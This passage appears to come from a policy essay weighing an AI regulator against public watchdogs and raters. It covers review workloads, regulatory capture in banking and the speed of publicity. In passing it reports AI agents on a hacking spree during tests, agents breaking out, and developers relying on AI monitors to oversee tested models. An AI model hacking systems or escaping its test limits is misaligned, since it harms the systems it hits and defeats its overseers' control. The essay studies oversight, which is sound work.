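METR's review of how fast Anthropic was improving its models took about two and a half people eleven weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks. Doing the same at eight developers would take 220 person-weeks, or about five people working full-time for a year. METR looked at only one kind of risk. A regulator that asked ten equally hard questions of each developer would need about 50 people.

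Reviewing all 21,000 facilities in the Toxics Release Inventory once, at METR's level of detail, would take about 13,000 people a full year. That workload is a good reason to let the public do much of the reviewing, but a weak reason when there are only eight companies to review, each with more than $500 million in revenue.

Close review would also help with some problems that outsiders can't solve. An inspector could have asked OpenAI why so many hacking tests shared one login to the same server, or what its staff did after the alert on 27 June. Cybersecurity reporter Derek Johnson (2026) notes in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that METR and similar groups have told Congress that many developers mainly use other AI systems to watch the models they are testing, or written instructions to restrain them. A regulator could find out how well these methods work at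 each company and require better ones where they fall short.

A reviewer might still have missed the danger. OpenAI's own staff saw the warnings and decided to carry on, and an official who visits every few months would know less than they did. The stronger argument for a regulator is that it could have set a rule in advance, for example that if agents break out, tests stop until someone outside the team agrees to restart them.

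### How few firms can capture a regulator

Regulators often become too sympathetic to the companies they supervise, a problem economists call capture. This is an obvious danger when there are only a few companies, because the same officials meet the same executives year after year, and an official who wants a better-paid job in the industry has only a few places to apply.

Banking provides a well-known warning. Carmen Segarra, an examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, was assigned to Goldman Sachs and concluded that it had no adequate policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed fired her in 2012. She said she was fired for refusing to change her finding. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit without settling who was right. She had secretly recorded her colleagues, and in the parts of the recordings that journalists published in 2014, some officials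 sounded reluctant to confront the bank.

AI would make this worse in one respect, because very few people can judge whether a safeguard against a misaligned model is adequate. Most of them work for the developers or might like to, and a government can't match the developers' pay. An agency could hire METR or borrow researchers from universities, but it would then rely on the same small community that already writes the ratings. Review by people who don't understand the technology could be worse than none, because a developer could cite their approval when someone criticized its plan.

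Politicians can also weaken a regulator or turn it against companies they dislike. The Trump administration sharply cut back OSHA's press releases after taking office in 2017. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which a bank automatically had to write a living will from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023, was below the new threshold. CSIS reports that a presidential order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. New York's new office may therefore have to defend its existence while it is still learning its job.

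When there are only a few firms, each one also has easy access to the people in charge. Semafor, cited by Duball, reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, circulated the first version of the White House commitments before President Trump met the heads of the AI companies. Since companies have to agree to a voluntary pledge and someone has to draft it, this is much less worrying than it would be if a company drafted the standards that a regulator used to judge its plan.

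### Is publicity harder to capture?

One argument for publicity is that it is fast. The Midas Project made its allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex five days after the model's release. California sued four months after the attack on Hugging Face, and bank regulators took almost four years from the first living wills to their first joint rejection. AI developers now release important models every few months, so if a verdict takes a year, hardly anyone may still be using the model.

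There are also many critics, and no company can easily win over all of them. If SaferAI became too friendly to a developer, the Future of Life Institute could still give that developer an F, and a journalist could ask why the two disagreed. A captured regulator is harder to correct because its opinion is the only official one and its evidence is mostly secret. For example, it took an insider's recordings to expose capture at the New York Fed.

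These are good reasons to keep the watchdogs, but weaker reasons not to add a regulator. The Midas Project was fast because it only needed to read two documents, but it could not find out whether the model really lacked autonomy. A quick regulator with access to the test results might have settled that in a few weeks. The raters also have weaknesses that look a lot like capture. They share donors, they need the companies' cooperation, and SaferAI has graded a plan it helped to write.

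A regulator's speed depends partly on how the law divides up the work. The bank regulators were slow in 2014 because two agencies had to agree. That requirement makes it harder for a captured agency to punish a bank for political reasons, but it also lets one lenient agency protect a bank from the other. In 2016 Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley each avoided a joint rejection because only one agency rejected its plan. The public could see the disagreement because both agencies had published their verdicts.
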